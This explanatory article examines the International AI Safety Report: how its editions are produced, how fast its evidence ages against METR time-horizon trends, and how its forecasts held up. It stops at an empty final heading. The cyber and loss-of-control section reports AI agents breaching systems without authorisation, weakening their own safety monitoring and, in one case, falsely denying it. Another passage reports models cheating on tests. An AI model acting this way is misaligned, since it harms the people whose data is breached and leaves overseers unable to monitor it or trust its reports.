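# The International AI Safety Report and the pace of AI progress

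## What the report is and how an edition is made

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as chatbots, image generators and coding agents. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they carry and how developers and governments can manage those risks. Governments agreed to support it in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government commissioned it, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired it from the start. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026.

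*International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), the first of two short updates between the full editions, opens by acknowledging that AI moves "too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep pace". Bengio writes in the foreword that significant changes can come within months and sometimes weeks. A full edition takes about a year to make. How that year is spent matters, because only some of the steps make the evidence older.

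### What governments asked for at Bletchley

The report was meant from the beginning to help a shared understanding of AI's risks keep pace with the technology's development. Rishi Sunak (2023), the UK's prime minister at the time, said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that this was necessary. He took the idea for the report from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which sums up climate science for governments.

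The mandate is a short UK government statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The European Union and twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, agreed to support a report on "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The report was to have a narrow scope, summarise existing research instead of producing new material, make no policy recommendations, and appear before the next summit. These aims are in some tension, because the governments wanted the latest research but also a synthesis of the best of it, which takes time to write and can only begin once the research exists.

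The same statement introduced Bengio as a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. Bengio also founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, which proved useful because Mila could hire the writers.

Five publications have followed. The two Key Updates are short reports on selected developments.

| Publication | Date | Summit |
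|---|---|---|
| Interim version | May 2024 | Seoul, May 2024 |
| First full edition | 29 January 2025 | Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | none |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | none |
| Second full edition | 3 February 2026 | India, February 2026 |

The summits have determined when everything except the Key Updates came out. The first full edition was originally planned for release by the end of 2024 but was slightly late. The next summit is further off, on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. A third edition timed to it would come about sixteen months after the second.

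### General-purpose AI and the evidence dilemma

The term "general-purpose" largely determines what goes into an edition. The February 2026 edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), contrasts general-purpose AI with systems that developers build for one specific function. A language model that drafts contracts, writes software and answers chemistry questions is an obvious example of general-purpose AI. Models that predict protein structure also count, because researchers can adapt them to other jobs, such as designing new molecules. A facial recognition system does not count. The distinction is not sharp, and Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, said in The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) that the writers had to negotiate it constantly.

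Because one model does many things, one release can affect several chapters of the report. A model that gets better at programming is more useful to software companies and to people who write malware, and it may change demand for junior programmers. The new ability shows up in test scores within days, but its effects on crime or jobs take much longer to measure.

Bengio and colleagues say this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma". If governments act before the evidence is clear, they may lock in rules that don't work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm first. For example, the early studies cited in the 2026 edition found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A minister could reasonably read that as a reason to act or to wait. Several AI companies faced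 the same choice in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards rather than wait for conclusive evidence.

Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, described the same dilemma in its preliminary report of July 2026. A government can use an assessment to learn what researchers know and where the gaps are as of a certain date, though this doesn't remove the dilemma. The assessment's value depends a good deal on how recent that date is.

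### From planning to publication: the 2026 edition

Planning for the second edition began almost as soon as the first was out, and ran from February to July 2025. Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, the first edition's lead writer and scientific lead, worked on it with Bengio as advisers. A team at this stage has to settle the scope, choose the writers and arrange their pay. Arranging the pay took until summer. *International Resource* (2025), a contract notice from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gives 3 June 2025 as the estimated start of the agreement that covers it.

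Governments, meanwhile, had to confirm their people on the Expert Advisory Panel, the group of national and international representatives who comment on drafts. The procedures call for a fresh look at the membership after each summit. In the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* list of panel members, as it stood on 4 July 2025, Australia's entry still read "Awaiting nomination". That was five months after the Paris summit. (Australia did later fill the seat, with Liming Zhu of its national science agency.)

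A team of more than thirty people drafted the full edition. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, oversaw the chapter leads, and specialists wrote on their own fields. Clare and Prunkl were also the lead writers of the First Key Update, which came out in October, so they had to divide their attention between the two that autumn.

The procedures for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), speed up drafting by allowing the writers to cite work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field is "developing at pace". Much AI research appears first as a preprint or a company document, and some of it never reaches a journal. If the writers had to wait for journals, they would miss a large part of what they are supposed to describe. But they must judge the quality of unreviewed sources themselves, which is one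 reason so many people read the drafts.

The first readers are outside specialists, who see early drafts of the sections in their own fields. The 2026 edition lists about seventy of these informal reviewers, including the labour economist David Autor and people who build tests for AI models. Errors are easy to fix at this point because no government has seen the text yet.

The writers then combine the sections into one draft and send it out much more widely. It goes to the Expert Advisory Panel and 24 senior advisers, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Eighteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also review it, as do thirty civil-society organisations. The panel contributes each country's view, the advisers check the science, and the companies know things about their own models that outsiders don't, though they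 also have an interest in how the text describes them.

This round is slow because many of the reviewers are institutions, whose members have to agree on a response before submitting it. AI Forum New Zealand, an industry and civil-society body that reviewed the 2025 edition, set up a special sub-committee of its executive council to prepare a response, because the draft was confidential. It says it was one of 80 organisations invited. Under the 2024 procedures, the panel also meets at least twice, the secretariat gathers its comments, and the panel reviews the report again when it is nearly final.

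Each edition has an evidence cut-off, the date after which new research no longer counts for that edition. The 2026 edition draws on evidence "published before December 2025". Writing of the first edition ended on 5 December 2024, according to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). A cut-off is hard to avoid because nobody would have checked a result added after the panel and advisers finished reading, which would weaken the claim that a hundred experts stand behind the text. As chair, Bengio did add a note on later developments to the first edition, but placed it before the main text, under his own name.

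After the cut-off, the report still needs final corrections, copyediting, design and the formatting of a very long list of references. The second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, as the chair's office announced through PR Newswire (2026), in time for the India summit later that month. That was about nine weeks after the cut-off at the end of November, compared with 55 days for the first edition.

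Planning took up nearly half the year but did little to make the evidence older, because the team could still include anything that came out before December. Each of the nine weeks at the end, however, added a week to the age of the newest finding in the edition. The effect of the review rounds is harder to judge because the edition's account of the process doesn't give their dates. But a section that a specialist drafted in August and revised only lightly afterwards may well rest on that summer's evidence, whatever the official cut-off was.

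### Who decides and who pays

The panel gives only technical feedback and does not approve the text, and neither its members nor the edition endorse any policy. Bengio and colleagues describe the writers, led by the chair, as having full discretion over the content, and the 2024 procedures leave the final wording to the chair. Panel members who still disagree with the near-final text can ask for their view to go into a footnote or an appendix. This probably saves a good deal of time, because a rule of unanimous approval would mean another round of negotiation whenever a government objected to a sentence. The ban on policy recommendations also helps, since it removes much of what governments would want to negotiate about.

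Companies have no veto either. On The AI Policy Podcast, Casper recalled that one very prominent AI organisation disliked a paragraph in the first chapter and failed to get it changed. Casper said writers had to act on comments from the chair and some of the formal advisers, but could turn down suggestions from industry and government. Casper was one of the writers, so this account of their independence deserves some caution, but it fits the written rules.

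The panel for the 2026 edition had nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. A US Commerce Department official sat on the panel for the first edition, but the United States did not back the second.

The UK does most of the administration. Its AI Security Institute (until 2025 the AI Safety Institute) houses the secretariat, which includes some staff from Mila. The UK government (2025) has promised to keep the secretariat going until the countries involved agree on a permanent international home for it. DSIT also pays Mila, which hires the writers, editors and designers. The contract for the 2026 edition was worth £720,000. DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) records £200,000 for the first report and its interim version together. These sums exclude the cost of the secretariat's civil servants.

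One government appoints the chair, pays the writers and holds the copyright. The protection against undue influence lies in how the money reaches the writers. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), an earlier notice about the same contract, argued that the writers must answer to Bengio and that hiring them through his own institute was the only way to arrange this. This keeps the chain of command short and also makes the report depend heavily on Bengio's judgement.

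### Why the 2026 edition covers less

The first full edition had sections on thirteen kinds of risk, and the second has eight. The second edition no longer has separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright, environmental effects, market concentration or the gap between countries in AI research. It adds a section on risks to human autonomy, which covers matters such as people's reliance on AI tools and their attachment to AI companions.

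Bengio and colleagues made the cut after what Bengio calls extensive consultation, and they give two reasons for it. They wanted to concentrate on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because scientific understanding is thinnest there and the evidence dilemma is most severe. They also wanted to avoid duplicating other assessments, especially that of the UN Scientific Panel, whose wider remit includes human rights and the environment. Neither reason implies that bias or privacy had become less serious.

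The narrower scope also brings the report closer to what governments first asked for. The 2023 mandate referred to a "narrowly defined scope" and to frontier AI, but the first edition went beyond that with chapters on copyright and energy use. A smaller scope should make an edition easier to produce and update. But the remaining topics, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, depend most directly on what the newest models can do, so a delay of a few months is likely to matter most for them.

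## How old the evidence is when a full edition is read

Both full editions came out about two months after their evidence cut-off. The second followed the first by 370 days, and by then the newest evidence in the first was fourteen months old. Someone who opened the first edition between those dates would have found its newest evidence about eight months old, on average.

Even if the first edition had appeared on the day its writers stopped work, the average age of its newest evidence when read would have dropped only from eight months to six. Those six months come from the wait for the next edition, and that wait seems likely to grow. In December 2026, the newest evidence in the second edition is a year old. If the third edition is timed to the Geneva summit in June 2027, that evidence will be nearly nineteen months old when the new edition appears.

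### The o3 results

The shorter delay caused a problem immediately. In December 2024, shortly after the first edition's cut-off, OpenAI announced early test results from a new model, o3. It scored well above every earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific and abstract reasoning, and it beat many human experts on some of them. One of the abstract reasoning results was a breakthrough that Bengio admits he had thought was out of reach until recently.

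Bengio discusses these results in the chair's note at the front of the edition. He explains that what seemed new was a model's ability to get past earlier limits when it had more computing power while working on a problem. This makes a model more expensive to use, but he points out that R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, showed the costs coming down. He asks that the edition's risk assessments "be read with the understanding that AI has gained capabilities" since they were written. He adds that nobody yet had evidence of o3's effects in the real world, or information that would confirm or rule out major new risks.

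Adding the note was sensible, and its technical reading has held up well. The 2026 edition treats extra computing power at the time of use as a main source of the past year's gains. But readers can learn from the note only which way the risk chapters are likely to be wrong, not by how much. An official reading the chapter on cyber offence could not tell whether to be slightly or much more worried.

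Some of the delay comes before the cut-off, while outsiders wait for access to a model and then test it, so a quicker report would not have removed that delay. In December 2024 the only figures on o3 were the early results that OpenAI had chosen to share. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, added o3 to its public measurements in April 2025.

### What a time horizon measures

Measuring how much the evidence has aged requires a scale that covers several years of models. Most tests are poor for this because new models soon get nearly everything right. The time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, is the best-known attempt at a scale that stays useful for longer. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person.

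METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, in roughly this form:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

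Here $t$ is the time a person needs to complete the task, $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

The horizon is measured by how long a task would take a person. People often misread it as the time for which an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do every two-hour job. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

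The horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for the best earlier models.

According to the 2026 edition's list of key developments, AI agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The list gives no success rate. It can hardly be 50%, because GPT-5 had passed two hours at that rate by August 2025. An 80% rate fits much better. Comparing the half-hour figure with a 50% figure from late 2026 would therefore exaggerate the change several times over.

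### How far behind the 2026 edition is

If the time horizon doubles every $d$ months, evidence that is $a$ months old understates the current one by a factor of $2^{a/d}$. If $d$ is four, the horizon doubles three times in a year, so year-old evidence understates it by a factor of eight.

The UN Scientific Panel's July 2026 report found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story. Using that range for $d$ gives the following factors for the 2026 edition. The last column assumes that the pace holds and that no new edition appears before the Geneva summit.

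| Doubling time | At publication, February 2026 (evidence 2 months old) | December 2026 (12 months) | June 2027 (19 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 1.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Four months | 1.4 | 8 | 27 |

The measurements so far favour the bottom row. The best 50% horizon rose from about 40 minutes in January 2025 to 137 minutes with GPT-5 by August. That is a factor of 3.4 in seven months, almost exactly what a four-month doubling time predicts. A seven-month doubling time would have given a factor of two. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time for that year at around 135 days, or about four and a half months.

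The longest 50% horizon that METR had published before the edition's cut-off was 173 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On 19 December 2025, too late for the edition, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same set of tasks. So the edition was behind by a factor of about 1.7 when it came out, somewhat more than predicted in either row of the table. This factor is very uncertain, though, because the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to about 21 hours.

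Seventeen days after the report was published, METR added an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5. In mid-January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would stay below roughly 15. The Opus 4.6 result surprised Cotra, and by 5 March the forecast already looked much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because the interval around it runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

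METR published new results on 20 November 2026. Relaying a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about eight times the horizon of Opus 4.5 and fourteen times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Faisal gives no success rate for the week-long tasks. If it is METR's usual 50%, the 2026 edition is now behind by at least the top of the UN panel's range. If it is 80%, the gap is wider.

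The UN panel's range may be too slow. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with more tasks and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. At 89 days, a year-old measurement would be too low by a factor of about 17.

These ageing factors are more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The ageing factors depend only on the doubling time, so most of this uncertainty does not affect them. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that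 ErnestScribbler could not test.

The multiples also don't measure equal amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes, and then get harder at a steady rate. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The coding gain reported in the 2026 edition, from under ten minutes to half an hour, falls mostly within this easier range. The gains since then fall beyond it, which suggests the edition is further out of date than the multiples alone imply.

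### Coding and mathematics

The edition's half-hour figure for coding is badly out of date for the kind of task METR uses, which is self-contained and which a computer can score. Ordinary work is messier, and horizons on it were much shorter in Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. In Faisal's account of the same analysis, the horizons on real work were an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine at Google.

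Both are shorter than half an hour. So the edition's figure was too optimistic for everyday programming even in November 2026, though far too pessimistic for the best test results. Naam's ratios deserve some caution because they compare measured work with estimates inferred from other test scores, not with METR's own measurements. But METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, and it found that agents do worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

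In mathematics, the edition reported gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That was correct, but a year later it gives the wrong impression of what AI can do in mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder counted how many of the 100 open problems that mathematicians discuss most had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, and found 32.

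A doubling time can't describe this change. Olympiad questions have known answers, and a strong student can solve them in an afternoon, but professionals had failed to solve these problems for decades. A reader who adjusted the edition's statement by a factor of eight would still misjudge the change.

### Cyberattacks and loss of control

The 2026 edition describes AI mainly as an aid to human attackers. Criminals and state-associated groups were using it in their operations, and an AI agent in one competition had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

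Nothing there has turned out to be false, but the scale has changed. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that combine automated tools with cheap AI models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen. The question about attackers and defenders therefore remains open.

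The edition contains much less about agents that break into systems unprompted, which became a public issue in 2026. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). The year's incidents with OpenAI's agents include a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In June an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government heard about it only in September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). In two later cases agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

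Bengio and colleagues use the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". They wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously.

The incidents arguably meet the first half of the definition for a short time, since the agents did things that nobody had authorised. They don't meet the second half, because the accounts describe agents that people caught rather than agents that nobody could stop. The edition's statement is therefore still true under that definition.

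That is less reassuring than it sounds. The definition covers only the worst outcome, so much can go wrong before anything meets it. The statement was also about what systems can do, and people regaining control each time doesn't show that they always could. The cases in which agents weakened their own monitoring matter most here, because developers rely heavily on monitoring to notice problems and step in. An official who read only "Current systems lack the capabilities" in late 2026 would not know any of this.

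### Findings that have aged slowly

Other parts of the edition have lasted much better. Bengio and colleagues warned that testing before release had become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. METR's experience during 2026 supports this warning. In January it removed or changed some of its tasks because models could easily cheat on them, and its staff now review suspicious runs by hand.

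Testers also began to run out of hard enough tasks. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its January set had only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The problem remained in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results. Its full title ends "and are getting harder to measure". Such warnings are likely to become more accurate as models improve.

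Performance has also remained uneven, although the specific weaknesses change. The edition's examples included counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long tasks. In November 2026 the clearest weakness was judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, one of the edition's writers, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. Even so, Faisal reports that METR rated one model's designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below" it.

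The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of employees. The likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error wherever a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without a checkable answer.

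The gaps in evidence about harm have barely closed. The edition said that scams, fraud and blackmail using AI-generated content were well documented, but that systematic data on how common they are remained limited. It also noted that developers have reasons to withhold important information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, drew on unusually close access to the company to study how much AI was speeding up AI research there. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A report with a later cut-off would still have lacked that evidence, much of which was ambiguous even to the people who saw it.

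## Shorter updates, scenarios and forecasts as remedies

The International AI Safety Report has tried to reduce the delay in two ways. Two Key Updates, published in autumn 2025, gave readers some newer evidence before the next full edition. The 2026 edition added scenarios and forecasts to 2030, which readers can still use after the evidence has aged.

### The October 2025 update

The Key Update of 15 October 2025 came out eight and a half months after the first full edition. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article Bengio, Clare and Prunkl published the same day, explains why they didn't wait for the next edition. In January, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new and their implications were uncertain. By October, millions of people used them daily. The three writers worried that people stop noticing a capability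 once it becomes ordinary, and then misjudge how fast capabilities are growing.

The update has about twenty pages before its references, while the 2026 edition has more than 150. The update covers capabilities and five areas with substantial new evidence: biological risk, cyberattacks, AI companions, jobs, and the monitoring of AI systems.

The update also had a lighter review. The Expert Advisory Panel still gave feedback, and the update lists 23 senior advisers, one fewer than the full edition. But Bengio and colleagues thank only five outside specialists for comments, compared with about seventy for the 2026 edition, and they list no companies or civil-society organisations as reviewers. Leaving those groups out probably saved a good deal of time.

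The main figures are below. Those for FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond appear in the article but not in the update.

| Test | What it consists of | Around the start of 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Over 2,500 expert-written questions in more than 100 subjects | 5% | 25% |
| FrontierMath | Unpublished mathematics problems, from olympiad to research level | 10% | 25% |
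| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics | 75% | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Small and medium-sized problems from real software projects | 40% | over 60% |

The article describes FrontierMath as problems that take experts hours or days, but according to the 2026 edition, that is true only of the hardest quarter. About another quarter are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a model could in principle score 25% without solving any research-level problems. For Humanity's Last Exam, the update compares the latest models with those of early 2024, which scored under 5%, so the rise looks slower than it does in the article. The update also cites an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which found that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong.

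None of these scores describes the models of December 2026. Models have now largely solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025, and the notable results in mathematics concern open problems, which a test with an answer key cannot include. GPQA Diamond was already of limited use in October 2025, because a score of 85% left only fifteen points for improvement.

The software figure was out of date on the day it appeared. The International AI Safety Report (2025) noted in its press release that scores had passed 70% after the writers finalised the text. That is a further ten points, about half the rise that the update had reported over most of a year.

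Even so, the update helped. Its newest test scores date from August 2025. If the end of that month counts as its cut-off, a reader of both documents between January 2025 and February 2026 had evidence that was about five months old on average, instead of eight. Publishing in early August, halfway between the editions, would have reduced the average age by only about two more weeks, so the timing mattered much less than having an update at all.

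This gain applies only to subjects where new evidence arrives quickly. On cyberattacks, the article reports that the best models' success at writing a working exploit for a known vulnerability in one attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025, but that it was still unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. On biology, the update cites a study in which language models troubleshot virology protocols better than 94% of the experts tested, but reports significant debate about whether current systems would substantially help a realistic attacker. On jobs, it found little effect on overall employment or wages. A short update can report new test scores, but settling questions like these requires studies that take longer.

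### The November 2025 update

*Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) turned to technical safeguards and risk management. It seems to have had a wider review than the October update. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) names four Australian civil-society and industry contributors, including the Gradient Institute and Harmony Intelligence. Bengio described the update in the International AI Safety Report's press release as an overview of progress in managing risks and of the gaps that remained.

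The update came out on 25 November, ten weeks before the next full edition and five days before that edition's evidence cut-off. Almost everything in it was therefore old enough to be included in that edition, which has its own chapters on risk management practices and technical safeguards. Readers got the material ten weeks earlier, but they would probably have gained more from the same document in May or June, when they had only the first edition.

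The 2026 edition reports that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues add that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of these practices into law.

The evidence on safeguards that autumn was mixed. Developers had put stronger protections on their most capable models, but the October update warned that users could get around many safeguards, for instance by claiming to need the information for legitimate research. Developers could also look for warning signs in the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers, but researchers had found that these steps don't always match how the model reached its answer.

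### No update since February 2026

No Key Update appears to have come out since the 2026 edition. The Australian department, which revised its page on 1 June 2026, still calls the November document the "second of 2 key updates". If the writers had kept to the 2025 interval, another would have appeared around 20 October 2026.

No government appears to have commissioned a third full edition. According to a notice on the UK government's page for the first edition by Bengio and colleagues, "updates and future reports" will appear on the report's own website. This suggests an intention to continue, but the notice gives no date. The next summit, planned for Geneva in June 2027 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026), would be the natural occasion, but no public announcement seems to connect a new edition to it.

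Time is getting short for publication in June 2027. The contract that paid for the 2026 edition had an estimated start eight months before publication. The equivalent date for a June 2027 edition was October 2026. Work may be under way without an announcement, and Bengio has been busy with the UN Scientific Panel, whose preliminary report Xinhua covered in July. But people who rely on the 2026 edition can't know when the next one will arrive.

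The two updates therefore show that a faster schedule is possible, but they don't establish one. In the press release for the November update, Bengio said the aim was to "continually provide" decision-makers with timely updates, but no further update has appeared in the year since.

### Four scenarios to 2030

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, drew on expert views and published evidence to develop four scenarios for AI in 2030. It worked with the report's team to include them in the 2026 edition. Each scenario describes AI systems in 2030 and how they got there, and includes a comparison from the history of technology.

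| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can use a computer and correct their own errors, but are poor at learning new skills | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
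| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer under general direction | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, and can revise their own broad goals | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially |

Progress stalls if current methods reach fundamental limits or investment drops sharply, and accelerates if developers find major new algorithms and AI systems contribute more and more to AI research.

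The edition describes all four scenarios as plausible but gives no probabilities, noting only that there is little expert consensus on which is most likely. In October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had written that capabilities were "more likely to continue improving than to plateau". The edition's description of expert disagreement is fair, but it leaves officials with a range from stagnation to systems that outperform people at most mental work, and no indication of how to weight the possibilities.

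### Forecasts with numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about future events, provided more specific predictions. Its experts gave a 50% chance that AI would answer 55% of the undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems correctly by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Their median forecast was that training and running AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They expected self-driving vehicles to still be in limited use then.

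Another pilot study in the edition asked how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, gave 8%. The estimate rose to 18% on the assumption that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long research projects. (This must be the superforecasters' estimate, because the specialists were already at 20%.)

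Other projections extend a trend. The edition starts from a time horizon of 30 minutes at 80% success, assumes it doubles every seven months, and concludes that AI could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. The 2030 figure follows from about seven doublings between the end of 2025 and the start of 2030, which multiply 30 minutes by about 128 to give 64 hours, or eight working days.

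Projections for computing power can depend heavily on the choice of dates. One passage in the edition states that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, and another states that it could grow roughly 3,000-fold if it keeps increasing fivefold each year. The two passages probably count from different years, since fivefold annual growth gives a 125-fold increase over three years and a 3,125-fold increase over five. Someone who quotes only one of the figures could therefore be off by a factor of 25.

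### How the projections did in 2026

The software projection was much too slow. At a seven-month doubling time, the 80% time horizon should have reached about an hour and forty minutes by November 2026. METR's results that month gave recent models a time horizon of about a working week, apparently at 50% success. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about five and a half times its 80% horizon. If that ratio still holds, the 80% horizon is now around seven hours.

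On that estimate, AI systems became able to complete tasks of several hours in 2026, and they should be able to complete tasks of three working days during 2027 even if the doubling time returns to seven months. If METR's figure is instead for 80% success, the edition's expectation for 2030 has already come true. Both readings are rough, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. They also hold only for self-contained tasks, not for ordinary programming work. Bengio and colleagues had warned that the test tasks leave out resource constraints, incomplete information and coordination with others.

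The mistake was partly avoidable. The doubling time averaged seven months over six years, but progress in 2025 had already been faster. Assuming a four-month doubling time would have given a forecast of four hours for November 2026, much closer to the estimate of seven hours.

The mathematics forecast also looks far too cautious. The experts had given only even odds of AI reaching 55% on undergraduate-level problems by 2027, but AI was already solving open research problems in 2026. It is too early to judge the electricity and vehicle forecasts, which are for 2030.

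The OECD's stall scenario can no longer happen as described, because in it capabilities stay largely unchanged after 2025. Progress could still stop, but at a higher level than the OECD imagined. The other three scenarios are harder to tell apart, because the abilities grouped in each have developed at different rates. In November 2026, the length of software tasks AI could complete was about two doublings short of a month, a level the OECD expected in 2030 only if rapid progress continued. On open-ended work that calls for judgement, the same models still fell short of what an employer would expect, which is closer to the OECD's "useful assistants". The acceleration scenario depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and much of the best evidence on that is confidential.

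### What a forecast can add

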